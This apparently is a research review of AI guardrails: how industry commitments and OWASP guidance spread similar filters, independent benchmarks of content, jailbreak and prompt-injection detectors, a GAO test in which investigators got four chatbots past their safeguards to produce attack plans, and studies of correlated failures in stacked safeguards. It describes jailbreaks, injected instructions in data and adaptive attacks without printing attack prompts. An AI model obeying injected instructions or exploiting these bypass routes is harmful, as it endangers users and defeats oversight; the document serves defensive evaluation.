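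*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the Seoul text with the Chinese one. In both, companies promise to test their models for severe dangers by attacking them, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to have internal bodies responsible for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. The differences between them reflect different national interests. The Chinese text says more about data security and has a specific line on open-source models, in which Chinese companies are strong, while the Seoul text concentrates on limits that developers should not cross.

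This is better evidence of copying than exists for most guardrails, because Singer could compare the wording and knew which text came first. But imitation doesn't fully explain why Chinese companies signed. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the commitments, and earlier proposals by the same industry alliance had become regulation, so a company had good reason to sign whatever it thought of the Seoul commitments. Among the AI products, only the near-identical hazard definitions of Llama Guard and MLCommons show an equally clear link between texts.

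The newest commitments come from the United States. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell two of the three big cloud guardrails, are not among the six. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

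All of these promises concern how a company governs itself. A developer could keep them all without selling a guardrail, and breaking them need not change the furniture shop's filter. The auditors could eventually affect products if they ask for test results as well as proof that a filter exists, but their appointment cannot explain products that came out three years earlier.

### How advice spreads through a profession

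Professional norms, one of the three sources of similarity that DiMaggio and Powell identified, can make companies alike without government rules. OWASP is the best-documented example for AI guardrails. Nearly 500 experts from cloud providers, AI companies, security firms and universities worked on its 2023 list of threats. They proposed 43 and voted repeatedly to narrow them to ten. Engineers from rival companies therefore agreed on a common list of problems before many of them had finished building products.

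People who describe AI security risks often work for companies that sell protection against them. Prompt Security, an AI security company, says its chief executive played a significant role in compiling the OWASP list. The list's founder is a senior executive at Exabeam, another security company. OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors with its latest edition, including the security firms F5 and WitnessAI, and OWASP also publishes a directory of AI security products. This doesn't show that a sponsor changed the list. Security firms see many attacks and have useful knowledge, and it seems unlikely that companies selling filters influenced the 2023 advice on prompt injection, given what it said.

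Vendors then use the OWASP list to sell their products. PID:one's *OWASP LLM01:2025* includes the company's own detection rules among the possible defences against prompt injection. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, summarises the new edition for the internet company Akamai and promotes Akamai's AI firewall. A customer who sees the same ten risks in several sales pitches may think that several companies identified them independently.

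Professional bodies reinforce the list by linking their guidance to it. Rempe (2025), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, matches each risk to recommendations from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and for prompt injection she begins with stricter handling of inputs. OWASP also maps its risks to NIST's framework. These links save security teams a lot of work, but they also mean that a buyer who finds input filtering in all three places can't treat them as independent endorsements.

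In its 2026 edition, OWASP tried to test its experts' opinions by comparing their ranking with thousands of recorded incidents. The two agree fairly well on excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools or permissions than it needs. They disagree on prompt injection, which would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies fight prompt injection hard, so fewer successful attacks become public. That could be right, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rare or if companies failed to notice them.

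Other professional channels are plausible, but there is less evidence for them. Security specialists meet at conferences such as Black Hat and DEF CON, which OWASP's project chair cites as evidence of demand for practical guidance. Engineers who change employers can take a design with them, and certification courses can teach thousands of people the same diagram with a filter at each end. Showing either influence would require tracing particular people or course materials to a later product decision. Such influence probably occurs sometimes, because software engineers share common training.

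### What customers ask for, and what they accept

A large customer can demand a filter more effectively than NIST can, because it can refuse to buy. For AI resources that an organisation gets from outside, NIST's profile lists filtering of inputs and outputs in the same sentence as purchasing procedures and background checks. It also suggests service-level agreements and independent reports on a supplier's controls. According to Real Python, security teams already use OWASP's list as a checklist to look for gaps in a system. A customer could easily add an item from that list to its purchasing form, such as whether the vendor blocks prompt injection.

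The wording of a customer's form would make a large difference. If a bank asks only whether a product has an output filter, each vendor just needs to have one. If the bank asks for detection and false-positive rates on a specified test, vendors have to run the test. These forms aren't public, so it isn't clear how often the decisive question is only whether a filter exists. Dated tender documents, along with a vendor's product plans from before and after the tender, would be much better evidence than the general advice in NIST's profile.

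Customers also accept many guardrails they didn't ask for. Microsoft applies a default guardrail to its models, and the furniture shop might well keep it because it works immediately and changing it takes time. If the shop already keeps its order records with Amazon, it can use Amazon's guardrails through the same account, perhaps with no new contract or security review. These conveniences would make many businesses' safeguards similar even if none of them had compared products.

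Default settings and links to cloud accounts explain similarity among customers better than similarity among vendors. Defaults could influence rivals indirectly if buyers come to expect whatever Microsoft switches on, but Amazon still makes customers assemble their own guardrail. The link to a cloud account helps explain why a customer chooses its existing supplier's guardrail, and why UiPath or Writer might rent a filter instead of building one.

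### Do buyers test what they buy?

If customers wanted guardrails mainly to satisfy a checklist, many would leave the default thresholds unchanged, skip testing on their own traffic and rarely read the logs. Vendors leave much of the logging and testing to customers, which makes this easy to do but doesn't show how many customers do it. The cloud providers could largely answer that question by publishing how many customers change the defaults or keep logs, without naming them.

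The evidence about AI developers is somewhat better. Few of the organisations the OECD analysed had systematically checked their controls against real-world results, a possible sign of decoupling. In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded nine companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified levels of danger.

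The reviewers relied largely on public documents, and several were already prominent critics of the industry. Their finding is also not quite decoupling, in which a company's conduct doesn't match its policy, as when it quietly ignores its promise to pause. A company that rewrites the promise to require less makes its policy match its conduct again. Outsiders can notice a rewritten promise more easily than an ignored one, so a review of public documents will tend to miss ignored promises.

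In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how safeguards can decay unintentionally. Normalisation of deviance means that people come to treat a departure from a safety rule as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. The idea comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen erosion in the rubber seals on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage looked more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

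Barkett and colleagues identify four causes, which they also find in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Commercial or political pressure makes safety checks look like delay. Past success gives false confidence. In large organisations, warnings don't reach the people who could act on them. Overseers also grow too close to those they oversee. Boeing's own employees, for example, did much of the certification work for the US regulator. Barkett and colleagues see all four causes in today's AI companies, which largely define and run their own safety evaluations.

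The same thing could happen to a purchased filter. Suppose the furniture shop's jailbreak filter blocks customers during a busy sale, so the manager switches it to log-only mode and forgets about it. The shop receives ten attacks a month, each with a 1% chance of causing harm that anyone there notices. The chance of a year without a noticed incident is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. After such a year, the manager might reasonably think the filter was never needed, while the purchasing form would still show that the shop has one.

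Barkett and colleagues chose their historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They also concede that the AI companies in their evidence may simply be learning and adapting. They propose checking whether a company's policies change in response to new safety information, which would suggest learning, or loosen in response to a competitor's move, which would suggest drift. The same test could be applied to a customer's guardrail settings. If a shop relaxed a threshold after reviewing 500 false alarms, that would be a sign of learning, but relaxing it on the morning of a sale probably would not be.

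Shared standards can still require a company to gather evidence. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares AI developers' safety policies with international risk management standards, which industries such as aviation and medical devices have refined over decades. Under those standards, a company should justify the level of risk it accepts, check whether its controls work and estimate the risk that remains. AI companies' own policies are often vague on these points. If the furniture shop followed the standards properly, it would have to find out how many attacks its filter missed, which a feature list would not require.

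These standards contain knowledge about managing risk, but very little of it concerns language models. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that the standards are often abstract and were not written with advanced AI in mind. The main international body reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic changed the design of its classifiers within one year. A standard can therefore require a company to test a filter without specifying which filter to use. The EU's Code works this way for the few developers it covers. They must report to regulators on how their safeguards meet the requirement and what limitations those safeguards have. Regulators receive the report with only the redactions that national security laws require, but developers don't have to publish it, so a customer choosing between filters may never see the results.

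## How well do guardrails perform in independent tests?

Most customers never see the reports that developers send to regulators, but they can read tests by outside researchers. The best of these tests run many guardrails on the same prompts and measure both detection and false alarms. The results seem to conflict. The leading filter in one test detected 95% of clearly harmful requests, but in another test it classified only a third of the new prompts correctly. US government investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tried.

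### Clearly harmful requests

BELLS-O is the broadest comparison. Waibl and colleagues, none of whom sells guardrails, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were purpose-built guard models or commercial filters, and the others were general-purpose LLMs, such as GPT-5.2, acting as judges.

For input filters they used 1,400 prompts: 300 harmless ones and 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They wrote 300 of the harmful prompts, took 420 from published datasets and had a language model write the other 380. They left out borderline cases, so errors in this test are errors on fairly easy material. These are the results for some of the 24 systems they ran on it:

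| System | Developer | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Alibaba | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general-purpose) | OpenAI | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | IBM | 93.1% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | Lakera | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| Moderation endpoint | OpenAI | 74.1% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety (one run) | Microsoft | 52.9% | 1.7% |
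| ShieldGemma 2B | Google | 18.3% | 0.0% |

On a separate set of 1,000 harmful answers, the five leading output filters detected 94% to 96%. The best guard models did about as well as the best general-purpose models and were typically about five times faster, so a good content filter need not be slow or expensive. But the most familiar filters, OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard 4 and Microsoft's filter, ranked 18th, 20th and 23rd out of 24 on detection, which suggests that a guardrail's popularity is a bad guide to its quality.

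Microsoft's overall score combines high detection rates in some categories with low rates in others. Its filter detected 90% of the hate speech, 93% of the sexual content, 90% of the self-harm prompts and 74% of those about physical harm, which roughly match Microsoft's own four categories. It detected only 7% of the requests for help with cyberattacks and 13% of those that threatened somebody's privacy. A customer would get approximately the hate filter Microsoft describes, but would be wrong to assume that "content safety" includes malware.

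Scores also depend heavily on settings. Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial. Its detection rate was 94.9% when the researchers counted "controversial" as harmful, and would have been 82.3% if they had counted only "unsafe".

BELLS-O leaves out most of the cloud products, including Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Google's Model Armor and Microsoft's Prompt Shields. A usage quota also limited the researchers to one run of Microsoft's harm filter, on inputs only. Many of the best performers are open models that a business would have to host itself or rent. A company that just turned on its cloud provider's guardrail would learn little from the top of the table.

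### When the rules come from a particular industry

Amazon's filter does appear in another benchmark, *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; also known as GuardSet-X). The researchers collected more than 150 policies from eight fields, including finance, law, education and social media. They extracted over 1,000 rules from the policies and had language models write examples that broke each rule, along with similar examples that complied. For example, a prompt asking for help with insider trading might have a harmless counterpart on the same subject.

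Amazon's filter detected between 27% and 80% of the violations, depending on the field. It detected 80% in cybersecurity, 53% in finance and 28% on messaging platforms. Microsoft's filter detected no more than 13% in any field and none in finance. The smaller of two IBM guard models detected between 55% and 90%.

Microsoft's poor result in finance is mostly because its filter covers hate, sex, violence and self-harm, not money laundering. Its 11% to 13% on social media is harder to excuse, since those four categories came largely from the social media business. Amazon lets customers choose which topics to ban, so a bank that wrote its own list might do much better than these figures, but it would need to test that itself.

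High detection could also come with many false alarms. Judging by its published scores, the IBM model caught 82% of the violations on messaging platforms, but more than a third of its flags were wrong. The harmless examples in this test were designed to resemble violations, so they were much harder to classify than those in BELLS-O.

Updating a filter does not always improve it. Llama Guard 2 detected 53% of the violations based on the EU's AI Act, while Llama Guard 4 detected 4%. Kang and colleagues found that newer versions in a family tend to cover more kinds of risk but can get worse at detecting common ones. Two of the researchers work for Virtue AI, an AI security company, but none of its products was among the 19 guardrails they compared.

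### New prompts

Developers can train a guard model on the same public prompts that researchers later use to test it, sometimes without knowing. Young (2025) checked for this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* by running ten open guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard, the leader in BELLS-O, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. All ten models did worse on the new prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 dropped the least, by 6.5 points.

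But the two sets of prompts also differ in their mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Several hundred of the public prompts were ordinary harmless conversations, which are easy to classify, while 135 of the 145 new ones were harmful. Even if Qwen3Guard classified every harmless public prompt correctly, it must have caught more than 80% of the harmful ones, compared with at most 36% of the new harmful prompts. So the drop is real, but on harmful prompts alone it could be as small as about 45 points.

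Young suspects that the models had already seen the public prompts in training. The BELLS-O results, which also compare published prompts with ones the researchers wrote themselves, suggest that this is only part of the explanation. All 24 systems detected a smaller share of the new prompts, although for one system the difference was tiny. Llama Guard 4 fell from 81% to 52%, but Qwen3Guard fell only from 98% to 91%. If unfamiliarity alone lowers Qwen3Guard's detection rate by about seven points, most of its steep drop in Young's test probably came from harder prompts. Young disguised the purpose of many new prompts, whereas Waibl and colleagues kept only requests whose intent was plain.

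Young also found that two guard models sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them. One was Granite Guardian 3.2, the model with the smallest drop. Users usually don't see a guard model's reply, so the main danger is that the surrounding software can't find a verdict in it and lets the request through.

### Jailbreaks

Detectors made specifically for jailbreaks have a different problem. Waibl and colleagues tested 19 systems on about 19,000 prompts from four datasets, including nearly 2,000 harmless requests written like jailbreaks.

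| System | Type | Harmful jailbreaks detected | Harmless requests in jailbreak form flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated detector | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| PIGuard | Dedicated detector | 72.7% | 58.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | Dedicated detector | About 52% | About 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | General-purpose | 81.5% | 7.6% |

All five dedicated detectors flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests. They seem to react more to the form of the prompt than to what the user wants. Some buyers may prefer that, since disguising a question about sofas is odd behavior and a shop may be happy to block it. Such customers are rare, so Lakera Guard is unlikely to block 82% of a shop's harmless traffic. But it also flagged 20% of the plain harmless prompts in the content test, which would be a serious problem for almost any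 business.

General-purpose models balanced detection and false alarms better than the specialised detectors, but they were slower, and the closed ones cost ten to a hundred times as much. Newer or larger models mainly reduced false alarms and rarely improved detection. For one of the 13 jailbreak techniques, 17 of the 19 systems detected less than half of the prompts that used it, and half the systems detected less than 12%.

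Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They point out that most jailbreak research attacks a model with no filter around it. They applied ten published attacks to seven models, using 417 harmful requests, and checked whether filters would have caught the prompt or the answer. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter, so earlier studies had probably overstated how well the attacks would work on a finished product.

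A business usually has only one or two of these filters, so it may miss prompts that at least one filter in the whole collection would catch. In the tests with Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, the original Prompt Guard missed at most 2% of the prompts from any attack. Llama Guard missed between 1% and 28%, depending on the attack, and OpenAI's endpoint missed between 14% and 76%.

Even when a filter misses an attack, the model may still refuse. Without any filter, the same attacks got a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 between 5% and 56% of the time. Xin and colleagues also used attacks designed to beat a model's own refusals, so their results don't show how well a filter would stop an attack designed to beat it.

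### One product, four different scores

Llama Guard appears in all four studies, and its scores range from terrible to excellent:

| Study | What Llama Guard had to detect | Share detected |
|---|---|---:|
| Waibl and colleagues (version 4) | Clearly harmful requests in 11 categories | 70% |
| Xin and colleagues | Nine published jailbreaks used on Llama 3.1, in the prompt or the answer | 72–99% |
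| Kang and colleagues (version 4) | Violations of rules in eight fields | 3–76% |
| Young (three earlier versions) | 935 harmful prompts, mostly from jailbreak collections | 5–22% |

These results can all be right because the researchers defined a correct answer differently. Xin and colleagues put a harmful request inside every jailbreak. A prompt from a jailbreak collection may contain no harmful request, only the text meant to weaken the model's defences. Llama Guard looks for harmful content, so it could reasonably pass such a prompt, but Young would count that as a miss. The software Young used to interpret each model's reply may also have misread some verdicts.

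The same reasoning explains why the wider results differ. A filter can recognise nearly all blunt requests in the categories its developers trained it on, but miss violations of a bank's rules because they didn't train it on those. It can also catch a published jailbreak that resembles its training data but miss a new one. An average of the four scores would therefore be meaningless, and anyone choosing a guardrail needs a test that resembles their own traffic.

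### Prompt injection

Two dedicated prompt-injection detectors, PIGuard and Lakera Guard, detected 92.1% and 95.6% of injections, while no general-purpose model detected more than 69.2%. PIGuard flagged only 0.3% of harmless texts, compared with 14.4% for Lakera Guard.

This evidence is thinner than the evidence for content filters. It comes from two datasets with 462 injections in total, and most of the detectors' lead comes from one dataset, which contains many instructions that would do little harm. The researchers had asked the general-purpose models whether a text was harmful, not whether it contained an injected instruction. GPT-5.2 detected 37% of the injections in that dataset but 96% in the other. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that a different question or dataset could change the ranking.

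More importantly, the test does not involve an agent with tools. The furniture shop might worry most about an instruction hidden in an order record that makes the chatbot send a customer's sofa to a stranger. To measure protection against that, researchers would have to let an agent read the record and then check what it did. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell filters for prompt injection, but the test includes none of these filters.

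### Attackers who keep trying

Benchmarks give each prompt one chance, but a real attacker can try something else after a refusal. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested this kind of attack on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that two of them produced information for making and setting off a bomb and the other two produced information for attacking the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. GAO confirmed that the plans were feasible by consulting experts and doing its own research and surveillance.

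All four platforms detected at least some of the investigators' activity and responded with refusals, deleted information, suspended accounts or similar measures. The investigators still got around the safeguards on every platform using common techniques.

This is strong evidence that a determined person can get past the full set of safeguards on a leading chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about filters, because a refusal may come from the model's training and an account suspension from a separate monitoring system. The result also doesn't give a detection rate, because one success after many failed attempts counts the same as success on the first try. It can't be used to rank the companies either. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that the investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of the two scenarios,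 so no platform faced both. The investigators also tested chatbots for the public, not the guardrails that a cloud provider sells to a shop.

GAO also notes that none of the information was new. The platforms assembled it into a workable plan within hours, which might otherwise have taken weeks or months. This kind of help may be hard for a filter to catch because each piece can look harmless by itself.

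A filter that blocks most attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from each failure, which raises the chance of success, and a platform can suspend the account, which lowers it. How the platform responds to repeated attempts may matter as much as the filter's detection rate.

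Other tests with adaptive adversaries mostly found similar results. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails with software that revised its attacks based on the guardrails' responses, and concluded that all 19 remained vulnerable. Young cites earlier research in which adaptive attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against leading models, though those attacks tested the models' own training, not a separate filter. An earlier review, GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

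Anthropic's filter for weapons questions is the main exception. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. The investigators' results don't contradict this, because a conventional bomb and an attack on the grid appear to fall outside the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects the filter covers. Vendors may be able to defend one narrow subject well against persistent attackers even if they can't defend everything.

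### A million prompts

False alarms outnumbered correct flags at the furniture shop when 1% of messages were harmful, and the imbalance grows when harmful messages are rarer. Suppose a company receives a million prompts, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. If its filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it correctly flags 950 harmful prompts but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 12 is correct.

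Improving detection would barely change this. A filter that caught 99% of the harmful prompts would add 40 correct flags and leave the 9,990 false ones. The false-positive rate has a much greater effect:

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.3% | 950 | 12,987 | 7% |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.05% | 950 | About 500 | 66% |

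Whether 9,990 false flags are tolerable depends on what happens to a flagged message. If the filter only adds a warning, perhaps nobody will mind. If it blocks the message, one harmless customer in a hundred doesn't get an answer. If a person spends one minute reviewing each flag, the company needs about 182 hours of work to find the 950 harmful prompts.

Current benchmarks are too small to establish how often guardrails flag harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts in BELLS-O, but Waibl and colleagues calculate that this result is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 1.3%, the rate in the table's worst row. By the same method, a tester would need about 3,800 harmless prompts with no false flags to be confident of a rate below 0.1%. Ordinary customer messages are easy to collect, so a business could run this test on its own traffic much more easily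 than it could measure detection of harmful prompts.

### When a vendor runs the comparison

Vendors publish comparisons too, and their own products usually do well. Guardrails AI, which sells guardrails, ranks 24 systems on six functions in its AI Guardrails Index. Its own products lead most categories, according to Waibl and colleagues. OpenAI's 2022 classifier and Meta's first Llama Guard also did well in their makers' own tests.

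The publisher's product therefore came first, or tied for first, in at least part of each of the three comparisons. A vendor may come first because it has the best product, and three cases are too few to estimate the size of any bias. But a vendor that came last would probably not publish the result, so a buyer should expect published comparisons to favor the publisher's product even if every number is accurate. OpenAI's comparison is the most convincing of the three because OpenAI also reported losing to Google's Perspective on most of the labels in Google's data.

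The way a vendor designs a test can also give its own filter an advantage. The vendor can choose harm categories that match the filter, or a threshold at which the filter does well. If the test produces a single overall score, the vendor also chooses how to weight each part. CircleGuardBench, from White Circle, combines accuracy, speed and resistance to attack in one number, so the ranking depends on how much weight White Circle gives to each.

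Bias can also enter a test unintentionally. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French company Mistral detected about 97% of the harmful prompts, far more than any other system. The researchers became suspicious because they had used another Mistral model to write some of those prompts. They concluded that the small model was recognising the other model's style. After they had a different model paraphrase the 380 generated prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

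The researchers may not have removed every such advantage. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to help select the generated prompts, and it then detected 77% of those but only 58% of the others. If neutral researchers can bias a test by accident, a vendor that uses the same LLM to train its guard model and write its benchmark could easily do so too.

### Which functions have good evidence?

Content filters have the best independent evidence that they work. Several open guard models reliably detect blunt requests in common harm categories, with few false alarms. The evidence is weaker for the products most businesses buy. Microsoft's filter works fairly well within its own categories, Amazon's has middling results on industry rules, and none of these studies tested Google's.

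The evidence for jailbreak detection is mixed. Filters can stop many published attacks, but the dedicated detectors either miss a large share of jailbreaks or flag a large share of harmless requests that resemble them.

Prompt-injection detectors are promising on short texts, but businesses mostly need them for agents that read documents and take actions. These studies include no results for checks on tool calls, although Amazon and Microsoft both sell them. Waibl and colleagues excluded agents because testing them would require realistic tools and tasks as well as a list of prompts.

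Filters for personal data and checks for made-up statements are also common, but only Guardrails AI's comparison covers them here. A filter for card numbers may need little proof, since a customer can test it in an afternoon with invented numbers. Checking whether an answer matches a shop's returns policy is much harder, and a buyer has little evidence beyond the vendor's claim that the product can do it.

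## Do stacked guardrails fail independently?

A vendor whose filter does badly in a benchmark can reply that nobody should rely on a single filter. If the furniture shop's input filter misses an attack, the output filter or a check on the tool call may still catch it. Security engineers call this layering defence in depth. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) endorses it because when one safeguard fails, others may still succeed, and compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". How much a second layer adds depends on how often both layers miss the same attack, which few people have measured.

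### The multiplication argument

Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 10% of what gets past the first, so only 1% of attacks get past both. A third filter would reduce that to 0.1%. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, multiplies its layers' miss rates this way but concedes that layers that all judge a text's meaning tend to fail on the same attacks. This is called correlated failure, in which safeguards miss the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent.

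For two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of attacks that both miss is:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one filter says nothing about the other, and 1 if the two filters miss exactly the same attacks. The first term is the multiplication argument, and the second is the correction for overlap. When both filters miss 10%, the square root is 0.09, which gives these results:

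| Correlation (r) | Attacks that both filters miss | Share of the first filter's misses that the second catches |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Even at a correlation of 0.5, the second filter nearly halves the number of missed attacks. Correlation therefore reduces the gain from a second layer, but the gain disappears only if the second filter misses every attack that the first one misses.

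Multiplying miss rates is most misleading when the filters are very good. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, 0.01% of attacks get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.2, 0.21% get past both, about 21 times as many.

### Two judges compared with a judge and a rule

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) tested the argument on five guardrails for agents. Each guardrail read the text of 1,119 proposed actions, such as commands to delete files, and should have blocked 560 of them. One guardrail was a rule layer, a set of 174 fixed text patterns. The other four were general-purpose LLMs acting as judges.

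| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Rule layer and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |

The two judges each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, including 29 that both missed. The second judge therefore caught only about half of what the first missed. The rule layer was less accurate than either judge, but it caught 52 of the 59 actions that the judge it was paired with missed.

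The last column converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. If n independent layers each miss a share p of attacks, a share pⁿ gets past all of them. Setting pⁿ equal to the measured joint miss rate gives n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(p). For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3. The rule layer and the judge have different miss rates, so Yang uses their geometric mean, √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, as p. This gives ln 0.0125 ÷ ln 0.119, or about 2.1.

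A value above two would mean the pair's misses overlapped less than expected by chance. This estimate is too uncertain to show that, because it rests on only seven joint misses and its 95% interval is 1.7 to 2.5. The interval for the two judges is 1.2 to 1.5, so a customer who paid for both would clearly get less than two layers' worth of protection. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

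Yang also found that a guardrail's own score is a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack. Extra cloud computing rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but they caught nothing that a stack of three judges and the original rules had missed. The judges had already caught nearly all the same actions. A vendor could truthfully advertise such an improvement without making its customers' stacks any safer.

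Results also depend on what counts as a catch. One judge, which Yang's records identify as GPT-5.5, asked for human review of 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. The lower rate applies only if someone is available to review those requests.

The result for the rule layer needs more caution than the result for the judges. Yang tested rules from software that Yang had developed, and the developers had tuned them on some of the same cases. The rule layer missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions in an area the rules did not target. At that rate, even an independent rule layer would let through about half of what its partner misses. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every guardrail missed most cases, the rule-and-judge pairs fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang therefore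 concludes that the main test detected no correlation between rules and judges, not that it established their independence.

People or language models wrote all the test cases in advance, and nobody adapted an attack to the guardrails, so the 1.3% rate applies only to this collection of actions. An attacker who knew the rules could look for actions that both layers miss.

### Three questions about joint failure

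An adaptive adversary also makes joint failure harder to define. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026), the researchers separate three questions that people often treat as one:

| Question | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker get the same harmful answers past both safeguards? | Results for the same request, with a different prompt tailored to each safeguard |
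| Do both safeguards fail on the same prompt? | Results when both safeguards receive identical prompts |
| How often does an attacker beat the whole stack? | Results of attacks on the assembled stack |

An attacker may get a forbidden answer past one filter with one prompt and past another with a different prompt, although neither prompt would get past both. The formula for the joint miss rate applies only when both filters receive the same prompt. Even then, it may not predict how an assembled stack performs, because one safeguard can change what the next one receives.

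Alotaibi and Ahmed added seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The safeguards were a guard model, two filters for unusual text, two detectors that read Vicuna's internal states, an added instruction that encourages refusal, and a system that runs altered copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote. Their attack software tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests and adapted to each safeguard.

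They first ran the attack three times with no safeguard. The runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. The 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, so none exceeded this baseline by more than 0.03, and the baseline itself varied by 0.09 between runs. The experiment therefore gives no sign that any of these pairs shares a weakness beyond the overlap that the attack produces by itself.

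Five of the seven safeguards did very little against this attacker. The attack succeeded 74% of the time without protection and between 72% and 75% of the time against those five. The majority-decision system reduced its success rate to 65%, and the guard model reduced it to 3%. The guard model's misses had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11 with those of the other safeguards, but this is weak evidence of independence. If one safeguard misses 3% of attacks and another misses 74%, the correlation between their misses can't exceed about 0.10, even when the weaker one misses every attack that the stronger one misses.

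A correlation between two safeguards can be misleading evidence of shared blind spots. In the test with identical prompts, two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1, but neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. The main model's own answers therefore determined both sets of results.

### What happened when the researchers assembled the stack

Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against all seven safeguards together and 3.0% against the guard model alone, a difference too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. Because the guard model accounted for most of the stack's protection, Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six safeguards without it. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time against those six together and 65% against the best of them alone. When the six were tested separately, only 47% of attempts had succeeded against every one, so stacking them reduced successful attacks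 by less than half as much as the separate tests implied. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

The full stack had a much larger effect on harmless requests. It refused 83 of 100 prompts that the benchmark's designers had written to match the harmful ones, while the main model refused eight with no safeguard. Testing the safeguards separately had again given too optimistic a result, because only 60 of the prompts had triggered a refusal from at least one of the seven. The other 23 refusals occurred only when the safeguards were combined. Two of the safeguards change how the main model answers, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

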